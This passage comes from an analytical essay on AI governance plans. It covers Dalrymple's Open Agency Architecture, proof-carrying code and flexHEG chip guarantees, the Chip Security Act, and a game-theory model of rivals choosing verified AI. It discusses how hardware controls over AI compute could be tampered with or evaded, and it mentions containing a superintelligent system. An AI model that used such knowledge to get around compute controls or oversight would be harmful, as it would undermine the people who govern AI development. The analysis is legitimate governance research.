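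Kolly and Segerie thought this could be very difficult. The stakeholders might be countries, religions, companies or even people not yet born, and someone would have to choose how to represent and weigh them. Counting each country equally would give Malta as much say as India, while counting each person equally would give India more than two thousand times as much. The bargaining program cannot choose the weights, because they must be set before it runs. The coalition would have to negotiate them among parties who know that whoever wins may shape the world's future.

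### What would hold others back in the meantime

The plan depends on a narrow window in which AI is good enough to help write the world model but nobody has yet built a dangerous general system. Kolly and Segerie thought the modelling would take more ability than publishing papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and that AI with roughly that much ability could start improving itself. The developers would therefore have to stop just when they had the most to gain from continuing.

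Kolly and Segerie estimated that the major AI companies would have to stop developing ever larger models for at least a year, or longer if the simulation needed a lot of computing power. The plan could fail quickly if one major company refused or general AI arrived early. They thought OpenAI's plan at the time, which was to have AI do much of the safety research, might be more realistic because it needed less capable systems.

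In his reply in their annex, Dalrymple conceded that his architecture "does not directly address the governance of AI R&D" but argued that it would make governance easier. Leaders should be more willing to join a coalition if they know how it will share the benefits and believe, as he thought many already did, that even the winner of a race might face catastrophe. He also argued that governments could defend limits on computing power on grounds of fairness as well as safety, and that early versions of the bargaining software could help the partners decide how to divide money and chips.

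These are good reasons to join a coalition but much weaker reasons for everyone else to stop. A company that stops gives up its lead right away and benefits only if the project succeeds years later. A company that expects to win safely on its own has little reason to accept that deal. Even a company that wants the coalition to succeed might keep training larger models in case the coalition fails.

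Dalrymple included one political condition among his technical assumptions. He hypothesized that verification could become practical soon enough that a coalition large enough to carry out the plan would gain by switching to it. But a coalition with enough people and chips to build the system might still be too small to stop a determined outsider. He also expected that if any of his assumptions proved false, the builders would find out before deployment, so the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That is true of the coalition's own system, but if outsiders had kept working on unverified AI, the failure would leave the world with less time and no defence against it.

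The roadmap in the annex was intended as the fastest feasible schedule. Segerie reviewed progress on the roadmap about two years later, after OpenAI had announced its o3 model.

| Stage | Target in the 2023 roadmap | Segerie's later view |
|---|---|---|
| Early research and small demonstrations | Third quarter of 2023 | Mostly not done |
| First projects inside AI companies | Fourth quarter of 2023 | No longer meaningful, because of ARIA |
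| Joint commitment by AI companies to invest more in the architecture | Late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028 | Almost there |
| International consortium to build the system | By 2029 | Coordination harder than he had expected |

The roadmap doesn't include the halt that Kolly and Segerie thought necessary. In the third stage, the companies agree to spend more on the safe system but not to spend less on anything else, so the agreement would not restrain anyone. The 2029 date was chosen partly so that people who want faster AI progress would not see the plan as a slowdown, which may have been good diplomacy.

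### The dispute over political feasibility

Readers disagreed about whether politics or mathematics was the larger obstacle. In a comment that Kolly and Segerie quote, Soares doubted that Dalrymple's technical hopes would work out, but called the plan "maybe feasible if they do". Another reader, who saw the plan as an elaborate way to keep an AI in a box, found the technical challenges daunting but was more sceptical about governance and coordination. A supporter who had spent more than twenty hours talking with Dalrymple gave the plan a 10–20% chance of becoming a credible alternative to ever larger language models within a couple of years.

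A later reviewer of the post did not believe that a good enough simulation would be as easy to build as the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva to which Dalrymple had compared the cost. He also doubted that anyone could prove a robot factory safe in this way, which he considered about the minimum the system would have to manage to be useful. Even if all the technical parts worked, he doubted that people would pay the extra cost of using them. This last objection is the hardest to answer with research, because a successful proof would not remove it.

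In a reply to a reader, Kolly said that the project's formal models probably should not be public. He accepted that guarding a model against theft makes it harder to recruit researchers and coordinate internationally, and he thought openness might be acceptable if training a policy in the simulation were so expensive that no other group could afford it. Secrecy makes sense because an accurate model of the world could also help an outsider train a dangerous agent. But it would also mean asking governments to trust a system whose most important assumptions many of their own experts could not inspect.

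Segerie became more pessimistic about cooperation in his retrospective. He praised Dalrymple for building coalitions, and judged that the ARIA funding and a position paper by well-known researchers had nearly completed the third stage. That seems generous, since neither committed an AI company to anything. But he wrote that international coordination was "an even bigger bottleneck than I thought", and that a "CERN for AI", an international AI laboratory, was hardly a mainstream political idea. He still considered this the only plan that could produce an AI able to end the acute risk period in a fairly ethical and democratic way, but he thought it probably wouldn't happen in time.

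Segerie added that the coordination problem affects every other plan too, and he pointed to a short analysis by Dalrymple. The readers who replied asked about the missing demonstrations and didn't discuss coordination. His defence is only partly right, because Yudkowsky's plan needed one project to succeed before the others, while a consortium needs many governments and companies to cooperate first. The consortium is much safer if it works, since no small group can decide everyone's future, but more things can stop it from getting started.

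The Open Agency Architecture therefore falls between the plans in which a powerful AI restrains everyone else and those in which governments do. Governments and companies must restrain themselves and others while the coalition builds the system, which is then supposed to take over restraining them. An agreement strong enough to hold back every serious rival for those years would already solve much of the problem. Dalrymple's system could still be worth building, because a temporary agreement may be possible where a permanent one is not. But the agreement has to come first, and neither he nor Kolly and Segerie explained how to get it.

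## 2023–2024: Proofs enforced by computer hardware

Dalrymple's coalition needed every serious rival to hold back for years while it built its verified system. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of the organization Beneficial AI Research, thought computer chips could enforce much of this restraint. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they proposed that the chips behind powerful AI should run only programs that come with a proof of safety. A program without a proof would not start, so the plan would not depend on careless or hostile developers agreeing to it.

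### Code that carries its own proof

The software half of the proposal builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in his 1998 thesis. The supplier of a program attaches a formal proof that the program obeys a stated rule, and the recipient's machine checks the proof before running the program. Early rules were modest, such as type safety, which stops a program from treating one kind of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to extend the method to rules such as never escaping human control and never inventing bioweapons.

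An untrusted AI could search for the proof, as in Dalrymple's plan for the electricity grid. It could also write the program, but not the checker, which can be very small. The checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, is only 300 lines long.

The other half of the plan is provably compliant hardware, meaning devices that can be proved to meet a formal specification. A GPU of this kind would check each program's proof and block any program without a valid one. Tegmark and Omohundro imagined similar controls on drones, DNA synthesisers and chip factories. If a terrorist group tried to use AI to design and release a virus, the design software would not produce the sequence without a proof that it was safe for humans, and GPUs would not run an uncertified substitute. The synthesiser would not make the DNA, and the drones meant to spread the virus would not take off.

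Such chips would also help with open models, which anyone can download and run. Ordinary regulation is hard to enforce once copies have spread, and Tegmark and Omohundro recall that one of Meta's language models leaked within a week of reaching academic researchers. A leaked copy would matter much less if every chip powerful enough to run it enforced the same rules.

In a December talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) said he wanted harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics". A proof about a chip can't quite guarantee that, because it describes a mathematical model of the chip, and an attacker may have physical access to the real one. Tegmark and Omohundro knew this, and their list of unsolved problems includes proofs of tamper detection and limits on the error in models of physical devices.

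It is even less clear how anyone would prove that a general AI system is safe. Tegmark and Omohundro expected that most powerful systems with proofs would not be neural networks, because the insides of language models look too messy to verify. Developers would still train a network, but AI tools would then extract what it had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. They argued that this code need not be slower than the network, because networks are better than other software at learning but not at running what they have learned. That may be true, but nobody has demonstrated such a conversion for a large language model. A chip that strictly applied their rule today would block every leading AI model, so a government that required such chips would in effect shut down most of the AI industry.

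They defended this strictness with an argument from logic. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every case a formal theory allows has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. This is a good reason to distrust a system whose safety nobody could ever prove. It is a much weaker reason to distrust systems that are safe but whose proofs are too long for anyone to find, and a strict chip would block those too.

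### Limits that a chip could measure

In their 2024 position paper on guaranteed-safe AI, Dalrymple, Tegmark, Omohundro and colleagues gave a more modest example of an AI system that manages a data centre renting computing power to many customers. The specification requires the system to honour commercial contracts, obey the law, including any compute caps, and protect against break-ins. The world model describes how the centre shares out its resources, keeps customers' work separate and secures its hardware with cryptography.

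This is much closer to something engineers could build, because the centre can measure computing use against a numerical cap. But the specification takes the cap from the law, so in a country without a legal cap, the same centre could host a training run of any size and still have a valid certificate. Where there is a cap, the certificate shows only that customers stayed below it, and a cap protects less as developers learn to do more with the same computing power.

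ARIA later commissioned three reports on a chip-level version called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). Dalrymple came up with the original concept. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed enclosure that contains an AI chip and a smaller "guarantee processor". The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions that pass between them. It can sign statements about what the chip has done and block work that breaks a rule.

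FlexHEG replaces the requirement for a proof that a program is safe with rules about things a processor can measure, such as how much computing went into a model, roughly where the chip is, and whether the model has taken a required test. This makes the design more realistic but leaves gaps. For example, if someone uses AI to look for weaknesses in a computer system, the chip cannot detect whether that person intends to repair the weaknesses or exploit them.

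### One training job, step by step

A hypothetical company has 10,000 of these chips and wants to train a general AI model. The law where it operates requires special approval for any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP.

The company must first pass an audit. The regulator then issues a licence, a digitally signed file that expires after a set period. Each guarantee processor checks the signature before letting a large job begin. If the company later breaks the rules, the regulator can stop it by not renewing the licence.

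The chips then have to measure the work. If each performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the cluster performs about 4.3 × 10²³ a day and reaches the limit in just over 23 days. No single chip can measure this total, so each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to the results it passes on. A receipt might record how much computing chips A, B and C each contributed to an intermediate result. Later processors add to the count, so the finished model comes with a total for all the computing since its random starting point. The company can then prove that it stayed below 10²⁵ operations without revealing the exact figure, its data or the model's design.

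Tegmark and Omohundro's chip would also require a proof certificate for the job. It seems feasible to prove that a training program will stop before 10²⁵ operations, since the program is an ordinary one, but nobody knows how to prove that the resulting model will be harmless. A flexHEG device could instead require automated tests of the model's abilities at regular intervals and halt training if a score is too high. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that making such tests reliable against a developer who wants to defeat them is a very difficult open problem.

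As long as the company meets the conditions, the guarantee processors let the work continue. On the 24th day they block the operation that would take the total over the limit, unless the company has approval for more. If the licence lapses, the chips could still allow a baseline set of uses that no authority could switch off, such as work on very small clusters.

If sensors in the enclosure detect interference, the device erases the secret key it uses to sign receipts. A stricter version would also permanently disable the AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that verifying past work requires only that tampering leave evidence for an inspector to find. A promise about future work needs the stricter version, because otherwise the owner could break the device open and keep using the chip.

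Engineers already have parts of this system, mostly built for other purposes.

| Step | What existed by 2025 | What was still a design |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Digital signatures, and chips that run only firmware signed by the manufacturer | Licences that an AI chip needs in order to keep working |
| Measurement | A prototype that monitors power use, and signed records of the software on a single server | Receipts that add up computing across thousands of chips |
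| Certificate check | Checkers for mathematical proofs and for some software | A safety proof for a general AI model |
| Permission or refusal | Network cards that separate customers' work in Amazon's data centres | A processor that blocks training above a limit |
| Tamper response | Sealed modules that protect cryptographic keys | A similar enclosure for AI chips, which can give off 1,200 watts of heat |

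*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEG devices "conceptual hardware modules", and nobody appears to have demonstrated a complete one as of late 2026.

### The comparison with nuclear treaties

Dalrymple and colleagues compare proof certificates, which could let AI rivals check on one another, to the verification of nuclear treaties. They argue that governments were able to ratify several of these treaties largely because each could check that the others were not using nuclear activities for military purposes.

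An inspector inside a rival's AI laboratory might learn how to copy its best work. A FlexHEG receipt can avoid this risk because it need reveal only that the laboratory kept to a limit. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see the technology's most distinctive advantages in international governance.

But a government also wants to know that its rival has no second, secret system, which a certificate for the first system cannot show. Petrie and colleagues propose to account for all the computing a data centre could have done. The hypothetical cluster above can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a 30-day month. If its receipts cover 95% of that, the unexplained remainder is about 6.5 × 10²³, far too little for a forbidden run that month. This works as long as inspectors know about every data centre. To make sure they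 do, Petrie and colleagues would monitor all the relevant chip factories and probably register every powerful AI chip with an international body.

No government has to accept these measures until it signs an agreement. The prospect of reliable verification may well make a treaty easier to sign. The nuclear comparison supports only that claim, because treaties gave the inspectors their right to inspect.

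### Who would put the mechanism on the chips

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged that their scheme needed a mandate. They compared it to drug approval, in which a company must satisfy experts at the US Food and Drug Administration before selling its product. For AI, enforcement would be automatic, because every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware "would be mandated" to block code without a proof. Yet they began their paper by saying there is little indication that AI regulation will be enough to resist competitive pressure. If governments cannot pass ordinary safety rules under that pressure, it is hard to see how they would pass one that stops today's models from running.

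The best reply is that hardware changes who has to cooperate. A rule for developers can fail if one developer ignores it, whereas a rule for chips depends mainly on the cooperation of a few manufacturers and the governments that can regulate them, because very few companies can make the most advanced chips. In Yudkowsky's terms, this would turn a unanimous strategy, which one defector can defeat, into a majoritarian one. That is a substantial improvement, although he doubted that majoritarian strategies would work in time.

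Petrie and colleagues suggest a gradual route that needs no sweeping law at the start. Companies already want hardware that protects their models and data from theft, and some of it can also produce signed records of what a chip has run. Governments could first require a more secure version for certain exports. Later, perhaps after a serious AI incident, the major powers could extend the requirement to their own data centres. Many chips would already have the mechanism by then, so the powers could begin checking each other without waiting for new hardware. This route is more plausible than starting with a broad mandate, but it still ends in an international agreement. Petrie and colleagues think a comprehensive agreement is very unlikely unless major states become convinced that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology.

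They also report a simple model of whether such an agreement would last. It would be stable if a defector had at most a 75% chance of winning the race, if the parties saw at least a 10% risk of catastrophe in uncoordinated development, and if they valued winning at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. These figures are close to break-even. If losing and catastrophe both count as zero, defecting is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement. By the same calculation, a government that valued winning at twice the existing balance of power would keep the agreement only if it put the risk of catastrophe at a third or more. Good hardware can lower a defector's chance of winning by exposing the defection sooner, but it cannot change how much a government values winning.

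Dalrymple had originally hoped to do without most of these institutions, and his first version of flexHEG came about as close as any design has to restraining AI by proof alone. The chips would enforce jointly agreed rules by themselves, without reporting to anyone, and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. The rules would also limit future rules, so that governments could not later use the chips for surveillance.

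Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that key parts of this vision were probably infeasible, at least for early devices. Many of the relevant safety properties still have no definition precise enough for a chip to check them. No one could justify fully trusting a new device before it had been widely used, so inspectors would have to check devices in person, which would require a register of their owners and locations. Governments might also see rules that bind their own chips as a violation of sovereignty.

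### Old chips, foreign chips and distrusted chips

Even a strict mandate would take years to have much effect, because the chips already in data centres lack the mechanism. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add it to all the leading designs. The older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful at the frontier. If manufacturers had begun in April 2025, when the report appeared, the changeover would have finished between late 2028 and early 2033. But Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the huge data centres that companies planned to build before 2030.

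They therefore prefer parts that engineers can add to existing servers. The network card is a promising candidate because the data that servers exchange during a large training run passes through it. Retrofitted parts would arrive sooner, but an attacker could separate them from the AI chip more easily, and a law would still have to require reluctant owners to install them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a cost increase of 1–2% would be acceptable in typical cases, and perhaps 5% where regulation demands it, but even a 1% increase gives owners a reason not to install the parts voluntarily.

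Older chips will gradually fall behind, but a model can be dangerous without being the most advanced in the world. Petrie and colleagues accept that flexHEG could govern only the frontier, and they leave smaller projects to intelligence agencies and other methods.

Foreign manufacturers are a harder problem. A country that makes its own AI chips can leave the mechanism out, and monitoring its factories requires its consent. Petrie and colleagues concede that such a country could gradually leave an agreement by making chips without guarantee processors. Replacing a large stock of chips takes time, so the other parties might get some warning, but they would need a response that does not depend on the hardware.

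Each country would also have to trust guarantee processors that came from elsewhere. Petrie and Aarne proposed publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly selected chips. A device could also contain three processors from different manufacturers and act on the majority result. Dalrymple (2025) argued in the talk *flexHEG* that the software could be sound. He cited HACMS, a project that the US military research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that engineers can write software without exploitable bugs.

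Physical security is less reassuring. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they don't know what this would cost per device, which matters a great deal because a large training run needs thousands of chips. They expect it would be difficult to tamper with a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed if the site also had cameras and inspections. That seems a reasonable standard for a treaty between governments that already watch each other closely, but it falls well short of making violations impossible.

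If the hardware worked, whoever set its rules would have enormous power. A group of states that could switch off most advanced chips would have some of the powers of Bostrom's singleton. Petrie and colleagues propose reducing this danger by requiring several major states to approve every change to the rules. Using the devices only for verification would give governments no new means of coercion, but they would then have to punish violations by ordinary means.

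### Chip-security law in 2026

The Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling AI chips to China, is the first test of whether governments will require such mechanisms. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee passed it in March 2026. The bill would also require manufacturers to report credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

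The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

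By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. That same week, Nvidia said it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can track the chips for US government audits. The timing suggests that politics had been at least as large an obstacle as engineering, at least for location tracking, which is among the simplest things a chip could verify.

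The bill requires much less than flexHEG. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out that the committee's version would accept periodic inspections in place of new hardware. Rehman also objects that the text does not require random or short-notice visits, which are normal in nuclear inspections. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the main requirement. Congress is also considering a separate measure that doesn't rely on chip hardware and would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their information (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*).

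The Chip Security Act is meant to establish where a chip is and would not limit what the chip computes. It would also cover only chips sent abroad, so a company could still train unverified general AI in an American data centre.

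## 2024: A British research agency models when rivals would choose verified AI

Devices like flexHEG can check compliance with an agreement, but governments first have to want one. Dalrymple's founding thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme explains why they might. Its appendix models AI development as a game in which two rivals each choose verified or unverified AI. If verified AI is quick enough to develop and brings enough benefit along the way, each rival will prefer it as long as the other chooses it too.

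In such a world, rivals would need good reason to trust each other, but nobody would have to force them to choose verified AI. Most of the numbers in the model are guesses, but Dalrymple published all of them, so anyone can check which guesses the conclusion depends on. It depends much less on the quality of the proofs than on what the rivals believe about ordinary AI and whether the winner shares the benefits.

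### What ARIA hoped to change

ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) sets out a budget of £59 million over four years, too little to pay for a system to defend the world against unverified general AI. Dalrymple wanted to use the money to change expert opinion by refuting three common claims: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that an AI system meeting such a specification could not compete economically, and that businesses would adopt mainstream AI anyway. To refute the last claim, he wanted at least one organization to keep a verified system in everyday use.

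He looked for fields where a small improvement is worth a lot of money. ARIA put the cost of balancing Britain's power grid at £7 billion for 2022/3, so even a slightly better controller could pay for the whole programme.

Dalrymple called the next step his "most aspirational theory of change". He hoped that scientists around the world would agree that developers could use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, and that such systems could eventually defend humanity against rogue AI. They would also have to agree that this would take less than 15 years, and that verified AI would meanwhile earn more than 5% of what unconstrained AI could. Cooperation would then become a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice.

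The rivals would still need a way to check on each other. Dalrymple therefore planned to open-source the programme's modelling languages and proof checkers. He pictured them as the basis of a "global assurance mechanism" that would let several parties verify certificates from one another's AI systems and confirm that each was following international norms. The machine-learning work would stay secret, because methods for making an AI system reliably meet any specification would also help people who write harmful ones.

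Dalrymple proposed modest cooperation with other countries through joint workshops, research visits and information-sharing. These were aimed particularly at countries whose citizens do not need British security clearance to study sensitive technology, a group that does not include China. The scheme was therefore likely to build trust among allies first, although the game is mainly about rivals.

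### Ten assumptions about a race

Each player in the game chooses a "safe design", meaning AI used only with quantitative guarantees, or "mainstream" AI, which has none. Dalrymple made ten assumptions, which in plain words are:

1. Each outcome depends on whether a player wins or loses the race, whether the winning AI is a safe design or mainstream, and whether it is aligned (does what it should) or causes an accident. That makes eight possible outcomes.
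2. An accident is less likely with a safe design.
3. A safe design yields a fraction α of the value of mainstream AI. A player who loses to an aligned mainstream AI keeps a fraction β of what the winner gets.
4. The safe design is less valuable only for the first T years, while the players use it to end the acute risk period. During that time it earns a fraction α₀ of what mainstream AI would.
5. If a safe design wins, the loser gets at least 99% as much as the winner.
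6. If both players make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning.
7. A player who chooses safe alone will rarely win, but if it does, the winning AI is a safe design.
8. If both choose safe, the winning AI is a safe design.
9. After an accident, nothing else matters.
10. An accident is worth 0, and winning with an aligned mainstream AI is worth 1.

The last assumption only sets the scale, as Celsius does by putting freezing at 0 and boiling at 100. The fifth is a substantive political promise. Dalrymple justified it by saying that a safe design, as he defined it, would be "multilateralist", so both players would share the benefits no matter who built it.

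To calculate α, he discounted future income. If money next year is worth γ times as much as money now, the first T years account for a share 1 − γᵀ of all future value and the years after that for γᵀ. The safe design earns only α₀ during the first period and everything afterwards, so

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

Dalrymple took his discount rate from the US federal funds rate, the overnight rate at which American banks lend to one another, which was then 5.33%, so γ is 1/1.0533. In his main example, the work takes ten years and α₀ is 16.9%. At that discount rate, the first decade contains about 40.5% of all future value and the later years 59.5%, so α is 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 0.66. By this measure, ten years of caution would give up about a third of AI's total potential value.

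The thesis gives inconsistent values for α₀: 16.9% in the worked example, 16.6% in the caption of a nearby chart, and 20% for the same scenario in an accessible edition. The difference hardly matters, because α stays between 0.66 and 0.68.

### Where the four payoffs come from

Dalrymple set the accident risk at 0.6% for a safe design and 50% for mainstream AI. He gave a player who alone chose the safe design a 5% chance of winning. He also set β at 10%, which makes losing to a rival's aligned mainstream AI nearly as bad as an accident.

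Dalrymple called the 50% figure "minimally confident" because a guess of 50% can be wrong by at most 50 percentage points, while any other guess could be further from the truth. It is not an estimate from evidence, but it is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about the risk. A government that has formed its own view will use its own figure.

If both players choose safe, there is a 99.4% chance of no accident. The winner then gets 0.663 and the loser 99% of that, and each player is equally likely to be either:

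0.994 × (½ × 0.663 + ½ × 0.657) ≈ 0.66

A player who chooses safe while the other chooses mainstream has a 5% chance of winning with the safe design. Otherwise it loses, and then has a 50% chance of keeping a tenth of the value:

0.05 × 0.994 × 0.663 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.08

The mainstream player in the same race probably wins, but half of its victories end in an accident. It also gets a small contribution from the races it loses to the safe design:

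0.95 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.657 ≈ 0.51

If both choose mainstream, half of all races end in an accident, and otherwise each player is equally likely to get 1 or 0.1:

0.5 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.1) ≈ 0.28

| Your choice | Other player chooses safe | Other player chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

This is a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate only if the other does. If the other player chooses safe, a player gets 0.66 from safe and 0.51 from mainstream. If the other chooses mainstream, a player gets 0.08 from safe and 0.28 from mainstream. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both choose safe and one in which both choose mainstream. Both players prefer the first, but either can persist once they are in it.

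### How much trust the safe choice needs

A player who doesn't know what its rival will do has to weigh the two columns. If p is the probability that the rival chooses safe, choosing safe pays more when

0.66p + 0.08(1 − p) > 0.51p + 0.28(1 − p)

which is true if p is above about 57%. Dalrymple did not publish this threshold, but it follows from his payoffs. A player who thinks its rival is equally likely to do either should race, even though both would be better off being careful.

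The players here lack assurance, meaning good reason for each to believe that the other will keep its word. The assurance can be quite imperfect. Suppose a player begins 50% confident that the other will keep its word, and inspectors who would catch a cheat one time in four find nothing. Its confidence should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75), or about 57%, which is just enough. An inspection regime that misses three quarters of all cheats could therefore decide the outcome of this game.

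*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar conclusion from a simpler model. It argues that a stag-hunt treaty does not strictly need enforcement, because neither side wants to break it once each is sure the other will keep it. Enforcement means changing the payoffs, usually with penalties, so that neither side gains by breaking the agreement. This is much harder to arrange between governments, because no court can force them to comply.

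### When assurance is no longer enough

Whether assurance is enough depends heavily on the accident risk of mainstream AI. Dalrymple charted this relationship using a lower discount rate than in his main example. The table below keeps that example's values and changes only the accident risk.

| Accident risk of mainstream AI | Kind of game | What makes safe the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Prisoner's dilemma | An expected penalty above 0.23 for defecting |
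| 20% | Prisoner's dilemma | An expected penalty above 0.14 |
| 40% | Stag hunt | 82% confidence in the other player |
| 50% | Stag hunt | 57% confidence |
| 60% | Stag hunt | 38% confidence |
| 80% | Stag hunt | 12% confidence |
| 95% | No conflict | Nothing further |

Below about 34%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating. Above about 93%, a player should choose safe even if its rival races, because winning with mainstream AI would almost certainly end in disaster. A player who believes the figure is that high needs no outside restraint. Between these limits, each player needs assurance that the other will also choose safe.

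If the risk is 10% and the other player chooses safe, choosing mainstream yields 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.03, or about 0.89, while choosing safe still yields 0.66. A player who is certain of its rival's honesty therefore gains 0.23 by cheating. More certificates from the rival would not remove this incentive, because they would only confirm that the rival had chosen safe.

To remove the temptation to cheat, the expected penalty (the chance of being caught times the size of the punishment) has to exceed 0.23, about 35% of what the agreement is worth to each player. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the punishment has to exceed 0.46. A punishment that took away everything the cheat had gained would deter only if inspectors caught more than about a quarter of cheats. The punishment would also have to come before the cheat won, because nobody could easily punish a country that already controlled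 a superintelligent AI.

A penalty of 0.3 would stop a player from cheating an honest rival, but not from joining a race it thought had already begun. When the rival races at a risk of 10%, the payoff from racing is about 0.38 higher than the payoff from staying safe. A penalty between 0.23 and 0.38 therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each player still needs assurance that the other will stay safe. Only a penalty above 0.38 would make staying safe the better choice whatever the other player did.

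### What the result depends on

The exact strength of the proofs matters little in the model. If the accident risk of the safe design were 20% instead of 0.6%, the game would still be a stag hunt, with cooperation as an equilibrium, because the alternative in the model is a coin toss. It would become a prisoner's dilemma only at about 24%, roughly forty times the risk Dalrymple assumed. An engineer would still find a 20% chance of disaster unacceptable.

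The promise to share is much more important. Dalrymple assumed that if a safe design won, the loser would get 99% as much as the winner. If the loser got only 10% as much, as it does with mainstream AI, two safe players could expect about 0.36 each, while a player who defected could expect 0.48. The game remains a stag hunt only if the loser gets at least about 49% of the winner's value.

A proof about a power grid cannot guarantee that the winner will share the benefits. The winner would have to be unable to keep them, or both players would have to trust it to share them. In his earlier plan for an Open Agency Architecture, Dalrymple proposed a bargaining program and a founding coalition for this purpose. In the two-player game, he assumed that the bargain would hold, so he assumed a solution to a large part of the political problem.

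The time needed also matters more than the money earned along the way. Dalrymple marked three scenarios on a chart of years against earnings to show how he thought a successful programme would change the game. The values of α and the confidence thresholds follow from his formula and his 50% accident risk.

| Scenario | Years of work | Earnings meanwhile (α₀) | Value kept (α) | Kind of game | Confidence needed |
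|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current perception | 30 | 3% | 0.23 | Deadlock | No amount is enough |
| Perception after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 0.54 | Stag hunt | 87% |
| Reality after a successful programme | 10 | 16.9% | 0.66 | Stag hunt | 57% |

In a deadlock, both players would rather race than both be careful, so there is no bargain to strike. According to Dalrymple, experts' pessimism about verified AI put the world in that position in 2024, and a convincing demonstration could move it into a stag hunt. The players would then decide based on what they believed at that point, which is the middle row, and each would need to be 87% sure that the other would be careful. Two suspicious governments could easily still race, even if the programme succeeded technically.

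The headline conditions of 15 years and 5% also slightly overstate how long the work can take. With early earnings of 5%, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the work takes more than about 14 years. Without those earnings, the limit is about 13 years. If the work took ten years and earned nothing, cooperation would still be an equilibrium, but each player would need to be 70% sure that the other would cooperate.

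In a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple estimated that tasks whose specifications allow only one correct answer make up 5–12% of GDP. He thought people could safely take answers to such tasks from a contained superintelligence. A share of GDP is not the same as a share of AI's profits, but using his estimate as a rough substitute for α₀, and keeping the ten-year schedule, raises the required confidence to 60–66%, which makes cooperation harder but still possible.

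The discount rate has a larger effect. At 5.33% a year, income more than ten years away loses over 40% of its value. That seems a strange way for a government to value the survival of its people, though it may suit an investor. At 1%, the rate Dalrymple used for his chart of accident risks, α rises to 0.92, and the game becomes a stag hunt at an accident risk of about 9%. Two governments that agree about the danger could therefore still disagree about cooperation because one discounts the future less.

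Similarly, a lot depends on how bad a disaster is compared with how good it would be to win. In Dalrymple's numbers, winning with mainstream AI is worth 0.34 more than the safe bargain and disaster 0.66 less. The crossover is therefore at roughly

0.34/(0.34 + 0.66) = 34%

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the same kind of formula to find the crossover. Its players choose whether to build superintelligence, and not building it is worth zero. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The paper cites Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei as having put the risk of disaster at 10% or more. Someone who put the risk at 10% would need penalties to keep an agreement under Dalrymple's main figures, but would need only assurance if they thought disaster was more than nine times as bad as winning was good.

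The right ratio is partly a moral question. Most people would presumably say that human extinction is far more than twice as bad as winning a technological race is good. One commenter on the post objected that victory might mean controlling the whole universe's resources, which could outweigh the harm of extinction, and that fast progress might save the decision-makers from dying of old age. These motives could matter in practice because the values in the game have to be those of the decision-makers, not the public.

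How bad it is to lose doesn't change the crossover in either model, because a player who defects against a careful rival has little risk of losing. But it affects how much trust the players need. If losing to a rival's aligned AI preserved half the winner's value instead of a tenth, the confidence needed at an accident risk of 50% would drop from 57% to 41%. Rivals who expected to live tolerably under each other's victory would therefore find it easier to be careful, even with the same technology.

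### More players, different beliefs and hidden projects

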